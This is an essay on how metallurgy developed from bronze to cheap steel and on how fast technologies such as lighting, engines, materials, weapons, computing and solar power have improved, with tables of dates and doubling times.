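Liu and Wood think cast iron came from combining bloomery smelting with bronze casting. Bloomery smelting reached central China around the eighth century BCE, probably from the Near East, and bronze founders there already made complicated clay moulds. Chinese craftsmen cast bronze handles directly onto iron blades, whereas Western smiths riveted theirs, so bronze founders and ironworkers in China probably worked together. By then the Chinese had been casting bronze for about a thousand years without making cast iron, which suggests that skill with bronze was not enough. The argument rests on finished objects, because archaeologists have found no bloomery furnaces from that time in central China. If it is right, cast iron is a good example of Brian Arthur's theory that inventions combine earlier ones, and of how long the lack of one technology may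 delay another.

European smelters could have made cast iron too, since a bloomery can produce it when workers supply more air. At Llwyn Du in Wales, smelters carried out an estimated 14,000 smelts in the fourteenth century but left very few discarded lumps of metal. The two that archaeologists analysed were high-carbon steel surrounded by cast iron. Liu and Wood infer that smelters usually put such lumps back into the furnace. Bloomeries wasted a lot of ore, leaving slag that was 50 to 75 per cent iron oxide, while slag from cast-iron production can contain less than 5 per cent. Yet Europeans did not widely adopt blast furnaces, which are built to make cast iron, until about 2,000 years after the Chinese.

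Liu and Wood also write that Europeans did not use fining or puddling until the end of the eighteenth century. They are right about puddling, which Henry Cort patented in 1784, but European forges had been converting cast iron by older methods for several centuries.

In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a way to remove the carbon in minutes. He blew air through molten cast iron, and the oxygen burned off carbon and silicon. This released enough heat to keep the metal liquid, even though its melting point rose as the carbon left. Before this, British steelmakers baked iron bars in charcoal for a week or more and, for the best steel, melted the baked bars in pots that held a few dozen kilograms. A Bessemer converter could treat several tonnes in about 20 minutes.

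### The gaps between the metals

The dates below are rough, and most refer to the earliest region.

| Step | Date used here | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Smelted copper | 5000 BCE | Early traces of smelting are easy to miss |
| Tin bronze | 3300 BCE | A disputed piece of foil from Serbia may be over 1,000 years older |
| First smelted iron | 2000–1800 BCE | The evidence is a few rusted pieces and some ambiguous texts |
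| Common iron, some of it steel | 1100 BCE | Egypt had few iron tools until the seventh century BCE |
| Cast-iron industry in China | 500 BCE | The earliest cast-iron fragment is from the eighth century BCE |
| Blast furnaces in Europe | 1350 CE | Sites in Sweden and Italy may be centuries older |
| Cheap bulk steel | 1856 CE | Bessemer's process failed with many ores at first |

Of the steps from bronze to steel, deliberate steelmaking is the hardest to date, because early iron often picked up some carbon by accident. Carbon spread evenly through an object would be good evidence that a smith made steel on purpose, and so would the crystals that form when a smith quenches steel. But those crystals form mainly at the surface and along the edges, which rust first. In a study of 51 iron objects from Cyprus, most of those from the eleventh and tenth centuries BCE at three sites had absorbed carbon.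 Two knives may have been quenched, though another researcher doubts it. At a fourth site, most of the later objects had not absorbed carbon, so the practice didn't simply become more common over time.

Archaeologists long dated a famous quenched and tempered pick from Mount Adir in northern Israel to the twelfth century BCE, but newer evidence puts it in the second century BCE. A better candidate for early steel is a chisel from ninth-century BCE Iberia with about 0.5 per cent carbon. According to *Bloomery Steel of the Early Iron Age from Iberia*, its maker cooled it fast without fully quenching it, and was probably applying Bronze Age heat-working methods to a new material.

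Rust may also make the use of iron look more recent than it is. In *The Advent of a Technology*, Downes (2026) cites measurements in which buried iron loses about 4 millimetres from its surface every thousand years, nine times as much as copper. At that rate, a bar 28 millimetres thick buried in 1500 BCE would have no metal left today. Downes concludes that only objects weighing several kilograms could survive from that time. Archaeologists have found much smaller pieces of early iron, so this conclusion is too strong, but the objects that rusted away probably make the gap between bronze and iron look longer than it was.

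On the dates in the table, bronze came 1,700 years after smelted copper, common iron 2,200 years after bronze, and cheap bulk steel about 2,950 years after common iron. Each gap is roughly a third longer than the one before, whereas writers usually cite shrinking gaps as evidence of exponential growth. Modis's formula, which gives a milestone less complexity the longer the time until the next one, would give common iron only three quarters as much complexity as bronze.

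The lengthening gaps are no better for predicting later steps. If the pattern had continued, the next major step after the Bessemer process would come in about the year 5700, but steelmakers had a rival process, the open-hearth furnace, within ten years.

Adding Chinese cast iron and fining to the list changes the pattern again. Cast iron came about 600 years after iron became common, fining about 250 years after that, and the Bessemer process some 2,100 years later. That looks like a burst of invention in the first millennium BCE and then a long standstill, although the list leaves out improvements in fuel, bellows and furnace size. Neither list fits a steady acceleration from the first smelted copper to modern steel.

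### Bronze swords, steel swords and nuclear weapons

According to a popular saying, more time passed between bronze swords and steel swords than between steel swords and nuclear weapons. The end date is 1945. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. The saying is therefore true only if the first steel sword was made after the midpoint between the first bronze sword and 1945.

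| First bronze sword | Date | Halfway to 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Arslantepe, Turkey | 3300–3000 BCE | 678–528 BCE |
| Naxos, Greece | 2800–2300 BCE | 428–178 BCE |
| Bronze swords in large numbers | 1700–1600 BCE | 123–173 CE |

The last two dates come from Kiel University's *The Bronze Sword*, which describes the Naxos weapons as copper swords or daggers. The Arslantepe swords are copper with arsenic, so neither group is bronze in the strict sense of copper with tin.

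The first steel sword is just as hard to choose. Radiocarbon dates put some iron swords from Luristan, in western Iran, in the twelfth or eleventh century BCE, though some researchers have preferred the eighth or seventh. The swords contain carbon, but it is unevenly distributed. If they count as steel and the earlier dates are right, the saying is false for every row of the table. A long sword from near Jericho, made about 600 BCE, is more clearly steel. With that sword as the first, the saying is true only if the Arslantepe swords are older than about 3140 BCE, which is possible but not established.

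If we start from the period when bronze swords became common, the saying is clearly wrong. For it to be true, the first steel sword would have to date from after 120 CE, but smiths had been making steel swords for centuries by then. The saying holds only if we use the earliest possible bronze sword and a fairly late steel one. Even then the two gaps are almost equal, so they show very little acceleration. The comparison is striking mainly because a nuclear weapon is a much bigger advance on a steel sword than a steel sword is on a bronze one, which the dates don't measure.

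Some improvements to swords came late for no obvious technical reason. Many early bronze swords had a blade riveted to a separate hilt, and the rivets tended to tear out during a slash. Later makers cast the blade with a tang, a tongue of metal that runs into the handle. According to the Kiel University page, the delay is hard to explain because founders already knew how to cast such a shape. Two Danish swords from about 1600 BCE even have a blade and hilt cast in one piece. So a long wait for an invention does not necessarily mean that it was difficult.

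### Why people switched to iron

The evidence that people switched from bronze to iron because iron made better weapons is weak. Most early iron-carbon objects from the southern Levant contain less than 0.3 per cent carbon, and archaeologists have found few reliable signs of quenching. Smiths may have learned to harden iron consistently because they were already using so much of it.

Another explanation is that tin ran short. According to Penn State, tin's scarcity meant that bronze weapons went mainly to nobles, while iron could equip whole armies. In the 1970s, archaeologists linked this scarcity to the collapse of several Bronze Age states around 1200 BCE, arguing that trade routes failed and smiths turned to iron because they could no longer get tin or copper. The Debrief's *3000-Year-Old Evidence of “Anomalous” Iron Production* still lists dwindling access to tin among the likely causes.

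The tin content of bronze did not fall in Greece, Cyprus or the southern Levant, though it should have if tin had run short for long. The copper industry in Cyprus seems to have grown in the twelfth century BCE, and the mines of the Wadi Arabah, south of the Dead Sea, became a major source of copper while iron was spreading. This evidence is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of tin or copper, though brief local shortages could have occurred without leaving a trace.

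Iron's main advantage was that its ore was easy to find, since iron is about a thousand times as common as copper in the Earth's crust. This explains how iron could become cheap but not why it spread after 1200 BCE, since the ore had always been there. A newer version of the argument adds that when the palaces lost control of long-distance trade, smaller communities had more reason to use local ore. At Tell Hammeh in Jordan, smelters produced perhaps 50 to 100 kilograms of iron a year in the tenth or ninth century BCE, apparently without much control by rulers. That fits the argument well, but almost no other early smelting site has such complete remains.

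People also needed to know how to smelt iron, and copper workers were the most likely to find out. They often smelted ores that contained iron, and some of the iron ended up as metal inside the copper. To test whether they could have used this iron, Downes smelted mixtures of copper and iron ore in reconstructed furnaces. He could separate usable pieces only in the most iron-rich smelt, which began with four parts iron to one part copper and produced metal that was 60 per cent iron. Copper workers would not normally have used such a mixture, so Downes rules out the idea that the first iron tools came straight from a copper furnace.

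But copper workers probably noticed the iron. Downes found that grey patches of iron became visible once the metal contained between 10 and 30 per cent of it. He estimates that smelters at Timna, in southern Israel, made about 600 tonnes of metal in 150 years. If 8 per cent of that was iron, they produced about 320 kilograms of unwanted iron a year. Copper with too much iron also reacted violently when Downes tried to cast it, so founders had a practical reason to learn to control iron.

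Cranfield University's *How a 3000 year old copper smelting site could be key* describes more direct evidence. In the 1950s, archaeologists found piles of haematite, an iron oxide, at Kvemo Bolnisi in Georgia and thought the site was an early iron workshop. A new analysis found that the workers were smelting copper and deliberately adding the haematite to increase the yield, so they clearly treated iron oxide as a separate material. The workshop shows how copper workers could have discovered iron smelting, but it is only about 3,000 years old, and people elsewhere had probably been smelting iron for centuries by then.

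None of this explains why iron remained rare for most of a thousand years after people first smelted it. Lack of demand is an unlikely reason, because people valued iron highly and would surely have made more if they could. Assyrian merchants in the early second millennium BCE recorded iron at up to 40 times the value of silver by weight. In a thirteenth-century BCE letter quoted by Liu and Wood, the Hittite king Hattusili III apologises to another king for having no good iron to send, explaining that it is a bad time for making it.

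Low and unreliable yields are therefore the most plausible reason for the delay. Better furnaces could have solved that problem, and the growth of local markets after 1200 BCE could then have helped iron spread. But archaeologists have no substantial remains of iron furnaces or smelting slag in the Near East from before about 1000 BCE, so they can't check when yields improved.

### Places without a bronze age

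Most societies in sub-Saharan Africa went from stone tools to iron without a bronze age. Scholars disagree about whether they invented iron smelting themselves or learned it from the north. If they invented it independently, long experience with bronze can't have been necessary, though some of them may have worked copper first.

People in the Andes made bronze but did not smelt iron before the Spanish arrived with steel, even though Peru, like Brazil and North America, has large deposits of iron ore. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* attributes this to a lack of iron resources in the Americas, which can't be the whole explanation. Plentiful ore did not by itself lead to iron smelting, even among skilled metalworkers.

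The gap between bronze and iron also varied where people adopted both. It was about 2,200 years in the Near East but only about 1,400 in China, where bronze began in the early second millennium BCE. In Japan, bronze and iron arrived from the mainland at nearly the same time. People in later regions could learn from others who already knew how to make these metals, so shorter gaps there don't mean that they invented things faster.

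### What drove the spread of weapons

To look for causes, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, recorded which of 46 military technologies were present in 35 regions over almost 10,000 years of pre-industrial history. The technologies covered metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. The researchers then tested which conditions in one century predicted a region's level of technology in the next.

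The region's existing level was by far the best predictor. The table shows the effects of the other conditions on a common scale, so a larger number means a stronger influence over one century.

| Condition in the previous century | Effect |
|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Languages related to those of advanced regions | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
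| Farm yields | 0.020 |
| Size or sophistication of the state | None detected |

Iron and cavalry could have scored well only because the measure of technology included metals and animals. Turchin and colleagues repeated the test with only projectiles, hand weapons, armour and fortifications, and got much the same result. They suggest that horsemen with iron weapons forced their neighbours to copy them or to build better defences. The result for farm yields, however, did not hold up in every test.

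Turchin and colleagues found no effect from the size of states, which is surprising because a large empire has more people and money for new weapons. They conclude that contact and competition with other societies mattered more. Around 300 CE, for example, Arabia had fairly small states but adopted many of the weapons used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade tied it more closely to Persia and Rome. But the study can't separate invention from copying, and the real cause may have been something else that changed along with trade or population.

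Turchin and colleagues say their results support Kremer's model, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The result for population fits this model, but the shape of the growth does not. After the fourth millennium BCE, the leading regions advanced at what they call a "fairly regular, almost linear pace". World population grew several dozen-fold over that period, so under the model the gains per century should have become far larger.

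The study's measure of technology may explain part of the conflict. A fixed list of 46 technologies can't show unlimited growth, and small and large improvements of the same type count equally. Regions that already had a high level of technology also tended to gain less in the following century, perhaps because further advances were harder to make, or only because few items on the list were left to adopt.

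The regions that started late accelerated until they caught up with the leaders. Sogdiana, in modern Uzbekistan, is the clearest example. Its progress was slow and then surged, and much of the surge probably came from adopting technologies that the leading regions already had. Those regions had been adding technologies at a fairly steady pace all along. A historian who studied only Sogdiana might instead attribute the surge to a burst of local invention.

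## How fast energy, lighting and materials have improved

Engineers can compare clocks by their daily error, or engines by their fuel use, across centuries without deciding which inventions count as milestones. They still have to choose what to measure, and different measures of the same technology can give very different growth rates.

### Improvement within a working life

Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, began with people's expectations. Inventors are productive for about thirty years. Lienhard supposed that in that time they and their customers neither demand nor absorb more than the percentage improvement they have come to expect from a device. If quality, Q, rises n-fold in each thirty-year working life, then after t years

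Q = Q₀n^(t/30)

This is exponential growth with a doubling time of 30(ln 2)/(ln n) years. Lienhard fitted it to fourteen technologies, using qualities that engineers wanted to improve, such as accuracy and efficiency, but not size for its own sake. The table lists eight of the technologies.

| Technology and quality | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 31 years |
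| Steam engines, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 23 years |
| Land vehicles, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 34 years |
| Drilled wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52-fold | 22 years |
| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5-fold | 7 years |
| Aircraft, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1-fold | 9 years |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 3 years |
| Computers, speed of addition | 1945–1970 | a trillion-fold | 9 months |

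Lienhard concluded that a technology improves at a constant rate once it is established, and that the acceleration came from new technologies improving faster than older ones. Technologies that began before about 1832 doubled in quality roughly every 30 years. After that, the doubling time of new technologies halved about every 25 years. He wrote that technology "began to breed more technology", and connected the change with professional engineers and research laboratories.

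His own figures don't fully support the constant rates. Clocks were wrong by about half an hour a day around 1400, 30 seconds in 1580, a tenth of a second in 1758 and 0.015 seconds in 1904. Accuracy therefore doubled every 31 years until 1580, every 22 years until 1758 and every 53 years after that. Clocks were improving more slowly after 1758, while other technologies were speeding up.

The acceleration after 1832 is also uncertain. Only four of the fourteen technologies began earlier, and at least one of the later rates looks much too high. Lienhard's figure for incandescent lamps implies that they became 141 times as efficient between 1880 and 1960. But measurements by the economist William Nordhaus, reported by HumanProgress, show filament bulbs improving only from 2.6 lumens of visible light per watt in 1883 to 14.2 in 1990. At that rate, efficiency doubled every 44 years, which is slower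 than the clocks improved.

The pattern may partly reflect the kind of technology rather than its date. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, tracked energy and information technologies over much the same period, from the late nineteenth century to about 2005. Their measures of energy technology improved by 3 to 13 per cent a year, and their measures of information technology by 19 to 37 per cent. Most of Lienhard's fastest examples are electronic. Since electronics came late, a list in order of date would show some acceleration even if mechanical devices had always improved at the same rate. Aircraft and refrigeration also improved quickly, though, so electronics can't explain the whole pattern.

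Lienhard's trend has not continued for every new technology. If it had, lithium-ion batteries, which date from the 1980s, would have doubled in quality about every five months. In Koh and Magee's data, the energy the best batteries could store per kilogram grew by 2.8 per cent a year up to 2005, doubling every 25 years.

### Engines and their ceiling

Early eighteenth-century engines built to Thomas Newcomen's design turned about 0.6 per cent of the heat from coal into work. James Watt's engines reached 3.7 per cent by 1792, and the best 1843 engine in Lienhard's table reached 14 per cent. According to Koh and Magee, steam turbines reached about 40 per cent by 2000.

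Combined-cycle plants are more efficient than steam plants because they use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* reports that efficiency grew by 1.5 per cent a year over the twentieth century for steam turbines alone, and by 1.8 per cent if the series ends with a combined-cycle plant. These rates imply that the combined-cycle plants of 2000 were about a third more efficient than steam plants, or roughly 54 per cent efficient.

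| Period | Best efficiency at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1742–1843 | 0.63% to 14.2% | 22 years |
| 1843–1902 | 14.2% to 26.8% | 65 years |
| 1902–2000 | 26.8% to about 54% | 97 years |

This slowdown was unavoidable. If efficiency had kept doubling every 22 years after 1843, it would have passed 100 per cent in about 1906. The laws of thermodynamics set an even lower ceiling for any engine that runs on heat:

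maximum efficiency = 1 − T_c/T_h

T_h is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and T_c is the temperature at which it gives off heat, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 30 °C, the maximum efficiency is 65 per cent. Gas burning at 1,500 °C raises the maximum to 83 per cent, which is why adding a gas turbine helps. An efficiency of 54 per cent cannot double again at any temperature, because it would exceed 100 per cent.

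Engine power per kilogram showed no such slowdown. Koh and Magee found that it rose by 5.3 per cent a year between 1881 and 2002, doubling about every 13 years, as gas turbines overtook piston engines. But power per dollar hardly improved in the last sixty years of their data. They suggest that manufacturers were spending money on fuel economy and on reducing noise and emissions, which this measure leaves out.

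Progress can also stop because people no longer want more of something. IEEE Spectrum reports that the speed of intercontinental travel rose from 35 kilometres per hour on ocean liners in 1900 to 885 on the Boeing 707 in 1958, doubling about every 12 years. Airliners have flown at nearly the same speed ever since, although military aircraft have flown much faster.

### The cost of light

The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood beside a light meter and then tested a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. He used such measurements to estimate how quickly lighting had become more efficient since people first sat around fires. The doubling times below are calculated from his yearly rates, as quoted by AIER, an American economics institute.

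| Period | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Open fires to Palaeolithic lamps | 0.0004% | 173,000 years |
| Palaeolithic to Babylonian lamps | 0.01% | 6,900 years |
| Babylonian lamps to candles around 1800 | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| 1800–1992 | 3.5% | 20 years |

This is much better evidence of acceleration than a list of milestones, because Nordhaus used the same unit throughout. The first rate is the least reliable. It spreads a tenfold improvement over more than half a million years, and an earlier date for the first fires would lower it further. Averages over such long periods could also hide short bursts of progress, but no plausible correction would bring the early rates close to 3.5 per cent a year.

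British lighting prices show the change of pace in more detail. Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* uses inflation-adjusted estimates by the economic historian Roger Fouquet. A million lumen-hours, about as much light as 120 candles give in 26 days, cost around £34,000 in the early 1300s, £10,000 to £15,000 in the 1700s and £2.15 in 2023. The price therefore took roughly 300 years to halve before the mid-eighteenth century, and has halved about every 22 years on average since then.

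Most of the gain in lighting efficiency came from new sources of light. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that candles became nearly three times as efficient between 1700 and 1900, doubling every 132 years. Gas lighting doubled in efficiency every 41 years between 1800 and 1950. The average efficiency of British lighting doubled faster, every 31 years between 1700 and 2000, because people kept switching to better sources.

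The acceleration is steeper when measured in working time. HumanProgress gives Nordhaus's estimates of the labour needed to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours: 58 hours with an open fire, 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. This labour halved only three or four times in all of history before 1800, then every 22 years in the nineteenth century and every 8.5 years in the twentieth.

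However, this measure counts higher wages as progress in lighting. If wages doubled every 35 years, as American income per person did, their growth accounts for nearly three of the eleven halvings after 1900. The halving time also depends on the final year chosen. According to the BBC, 60 hours of work bought 10 days of light from a bulb in 1900, 10 years in 1990 and 52 years shortly afterwards, when compact fluorescent bulbs arrived. If the series ended in 1990, the halving time for the twentieth century would be nearly 11 years.

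Lamp efficiency also has a limit of 683 lumens per watt, which only a perfect lamp producing pure green light could reach. The best LED lamps already produce about 200, so fewer than two doublings are left. The price of light could keep falling after that if electricity or lamps became cheaper.

### Stronger materials and more compounds

A useful measure of a material is its strength for its weight, which is the pull it can take before it breaks, divided by its density. The figures below are typical modern values, and the dates for bronze and steel are rough.

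| Material | Date | Strength (megapascals) | Density (g/cm³) | Strength for weight, bronze = 1 | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast tin bronze | 3300 BCE | 300 | 8.8 | 1 | – |
| Hardened steel | 500 BCE | 1,000 | 7.85 | 3.7 | 1,500 years |
| Early commercial carbon fibre | 1971 | 3,500 | 1.76 | 58 | 620 years |
| Strong modern carbon fibre | 2014 | 7,000 | 1.79 | 115 | 44 years |

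The doubling times shrink, but the comparison overstates carbon fibre's advantage. Any material is stronger as a thin fibre than as a solid block, and steel wire can reach about 2,500 megapascals, which would put it at 9 on the bronze scale. Engineers also have to set carbon fibres in resin, which roughly halves their strength for weight, and the composite is much weaker across the fibres than along them. Even so, carbon fibre is a large improvement, and most of the gain since bronze came in the twentieth century.

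The strength of chemical bonds limits how strong a material can be for its weight. Flawless graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, has a strength of about 130,000 megapascals. It is roughly 15 times as strong for its weight as the best fibre in the table, which leaves room for fewer than four more doublings.

Methods of making materials have improved more slowly. IEEE Spectrum reports that the energy needed to produce a tonne of steel fell from about 50 gigajoules in 1950 to less than 20 in 2010, or 1.7 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 41 years. Separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes about 7 gigajoules per tonne, so steelmakers who start from ore can't halve the figure many more times.

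The number of known chemical compounds has no limit in sight. *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* reports that the number of new substances has doubled every 16 years since 1800, or grown by about 4.4 per cent a year. These roughly thirteen doublings came at a fairly steady rate, with no obvious break in the 1830s, making this one of the best examples of long exponential growth on record. *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s* counts 11,356 substances recorded by 1868, just before Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table.

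The two world wars caused large but temporary drops in the production of new substances. According to the chemist Guillermo Restrepo, the First World War set production back by about 30 years and the Second by about 15. On a trend that doubles every 16 years, those setbacks are falls of roughly three quarters and one half.

How chemists work may help explain why growth was exponential. They usually combine a less familiar substance with one of a small set of well-understood ones, such as acetic anhydride. If that set stays small, doubling the number of known substances only doubles the number of possible reactions. Growth could be hyperbolic, as in the models of recombination, if chemists tried every pair. But a growing number of researchers could have produced the same curve, as with scientific papers. The count also measures their output better than it measures the quality of materials.

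### Eight hundred years of small arms

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, looked for a long-term trend in weapons that one foot soldier can use, from medieval bows to assault rifles. They collected figures for more than 120 weapons. The energy of the projectile, an obvious measure of power, showed no regular trend, so they combined four properties into an index:

index = 0.0000011 × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

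V is the projectile's speed in metres per second, D is the effective range in metres, M is the projectile's mass in kilograms and R is the number of shots per minute. The table applies the formula to six of their weapons.

| Weapon | Date | Projectile energy (joules) | Range (metres) | Shots per minute | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 110 | 75 | 5 | 29 |
| Handgonne, an early gun | 1350 | 420 | 25 | 0.5 | 5 |
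| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 3,100 | 75 | 1 | 680 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 3,400 | 75 | 3 | 1,100 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 1,900 | 270 | 7 | 21,000 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1,700 | 550 | 700 | 1,100,000 |

Projectile energy rose about 30-fold between the longbow and the Brown Bess, then halved as armies adopted lighter bullets. The index rose a thousandfold over that later period. On the curve Kott and colleagues preferred, the index's doubling time fell from 91 years in 1400 to 30 in 1800 and 23 in 2000, so it grew faster than exponentially.

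The regularity is partly a product of the method. Kott and colleagues fitted the exponents in the formula together with the curve, looking for the combination of properties that would follow each proposed curve most closely. When they assumed exponential growth, they got a different index, which gave almost no weight to the rate of fire. They rejected it because armies had tried so hard to make guns fire faster. That objection is reasonable, but it comes from judgement about weapons and not from the fit, since the exponential accounted for 94 per cent of the variation, compared with 95.5 per cent for their preferred curve.

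They also tried two exponentials with a break in 1832, the date from Lienhard's study. This fitted slightly better still, at 96.1 per cent, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the preferred curve predicted later weapons from earlier ones more accurately, with an average error of 11 per cent instead of 15. So the same weapons data are compatible with steady exponential growth, continuous acceleration or a single change of pace, depending on the index and the test.

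### Jumps worth a century

Smooth curves can also hide sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on an AI Impacts survey of 37 technological trends. AI Impacts measured each jump by how long the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. For example, if a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5 and was 95 years ahead of schedule.

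Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at a record temperature.

These jumps are less common than the list suggests. The researchers mostly chose trends they expected to contain jumps, yet only about a third had one that was both large and clear. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress.

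Some of these jumps also depended on a narrow measure. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but not clearly more for their cost. Aircraft speeds had been rising gradually for years, but the transatlantic speed record jumped only when planes could fly far enough to cross.

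How far ahead of its time an invention appears depends as much on the expected curve as on the measure. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which put the ship only 11 to 13 years early. That hyperbola would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

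Changes in the rate of progress were more common than large jumps. Grace found that the rate changed sharply in 15 trends, 14 of which also had a jump at the same time. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. In an earlier case from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the doubling time for book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of printing.

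The height of the tallest buildings shows that a surge does not always lead to lasting growth. The record rose from 5 metres to 13 over 7,000 years, and then the Egyptians reached 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

### Why computing and solar power are different

Computing has improved much faster than engines or steel for over a century. Koh and Magee found that calculations per second grew by 37 per cent a year between 1890 and 2004, doubling about every two years. One reason is that a piece of information has no fixed size, so engineers can keep shrinking the transistor that stores it. This lets them fit more transistors on a chip and, for several decades, also made each one run faster on less power. Car engines and beams can't shrink to the same extent because they still have to move a car or hold up a floor.

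Koh and Magee add that every conversion of energy wastes some of it, while the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that information can in principle travel without loss. They also think computers are easier to divide into separate parts, which different teams can improve independently. An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM explains that fast chips aren't enough, because computer systems must also be able to use the extra speed and customers must adopt the new systems quickly.

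Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, divided almost all US patents into 1,757 groups and estimated how fast each technology improves. Their yearly rates run from 1.9 per cent, for devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8 per cent, for software that manages computer networks. Most of the fastest groups were software, which suggests how unusual computing is. But they estimated the rates from how central each group's patents are in the citation network, a method tested on only 30 technologies. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so the highest rates are among the least certain. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) gives a narrower range of 3 to 65 per cent, from earlier measurements of 28 technologies.

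Solar power is an exception among energy technologies, but mainly in price. Solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, so their price halved about every five years. The efficiency of silicon cells has risen much less, from 6 per cent in 1954 to about 27 per cent, and their theoretical limit is about 29 per cent. Whether solar technology appears to be improving exponentially or approaching its ceiling therefore depends on whether one measures price or efficiency.

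The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that transistors shrank because of research, and that making more chips would not have been enough. Mass production mattered more for solar panels. Their price has fallen by at least a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. This pattern is called Wright's law, and it produces an exponential fall in price over time only if total production also grows exponentially. Better designs also arrive as time passes, so production can't be the only cause of falling prices. A study of American military production in the Second World War, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs.

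Solar power could get cheaper so quickly under Wright's law because the industry started out tiny and made small, identical panels. If the price falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of total production, it halves after about three doublings. That takes about six years if total production doubles every two years, but about 60 years if it doubles every twenty, as it might in an industry as old and large as steel.

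## Whether better technology means better understanding

Most of the evidence so far measures what people could make, sell or publish. Understanding is harder to date, but we know roughly when people learned to make fire and steel and when chemists explained the processes. In both cases, the know-how came far earlier than the explanation.

### How chemists explained fire and steel

People may have been making fire for 400,000 years before anyone correctly explained burning. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that anything that burns contains phlogiston, a substance that escapes during burning. They thought a metal consisted of phlogiston and the powder left after the metal burns. The theory could explain smelting, because charcoal burns well and could supply the phlogiston that turned ore into metal. But burning 100 grams of iron leaves about 138 grams of black oxide, so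 the escaping phlogiston would need to have negative weight.

In 1777 Antoine Lavoisier proposed instead that a burning metal takes up oxygen, which Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley had discovered a few years earlier. As Le Coze points out in *Histoires de fontes. Entre le phlogistique et la plombagine* (2008), chemists could test this explanation by weighing. They could then work out how much of each substance a reaction needs and account for everything it produces.

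The benefits to industry came later. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2004), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, finds that chemistry did not produce many new techniques until the mid-nineteenth century. Even the safety lamp that the chemist Humphry Davy designed for coal mines is a doubtful example of chemistry's contribution, because the railway engineer George Stephenson designed a similar one at about the same time.

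Chemists' explanations of steel did not improve steadily. In 1722 René Réaumur ranked wrought iron, steel and cast iron by how much "sulphurs and salts" he thought each contained. He had the wrong substance, but his order matches their carbon content. In 1781 the Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman attributed the differences to plumbago, or graphite, instead. Five years later Vandermonde, Berthollet and Monge of the French Academy of Sciences reported that carbon from charcoal dissolves in iron and spreads evenly through it. *Steel*, an early Encyclopaedia Britannica entry, describes a test of this idea in which the chemist Guyton de Morveau sealed a diamond, which is pure carbon, inside a small crucible of soft iron to see whether it would turn the iron into steel.

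The three academicians also repeated a mistake of Lavoisier's. In 1782 he had dissolved iron in acid and measured the hydrogen that came off, which he thought showed how much oxygen the metal was taking up. Cast iron gave off an eighth less hydrogen than wrought iron, so he concluded that an eighth of the cast iron was already oxide. But the amount of hydrogen depends on how much iron dissolves, and some of the hydrogen had combined with carbon from the cast iron. Following Lavoisier, the academicians thought that cast iron was full of oxygen, and they rejected the correct view, which Réaumur had reached more than sixty years earlier, that steel lies between cast iron and wrought iron.

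On their theory, a refiner had to remove oxygen from cast iron by keeping it in contact with charcoal. Henry Cort's puddling process did almost the opposite, keeping the burning fuel in a separate chamber and letting air burn the carbon out of the metal. Puddling worked very well, and by 1836 Britain was making 650,000 tonnes of iron a year while France made 200,000. The theory can't explain the whole difference, but it didn't help French ironmasters with puddling.

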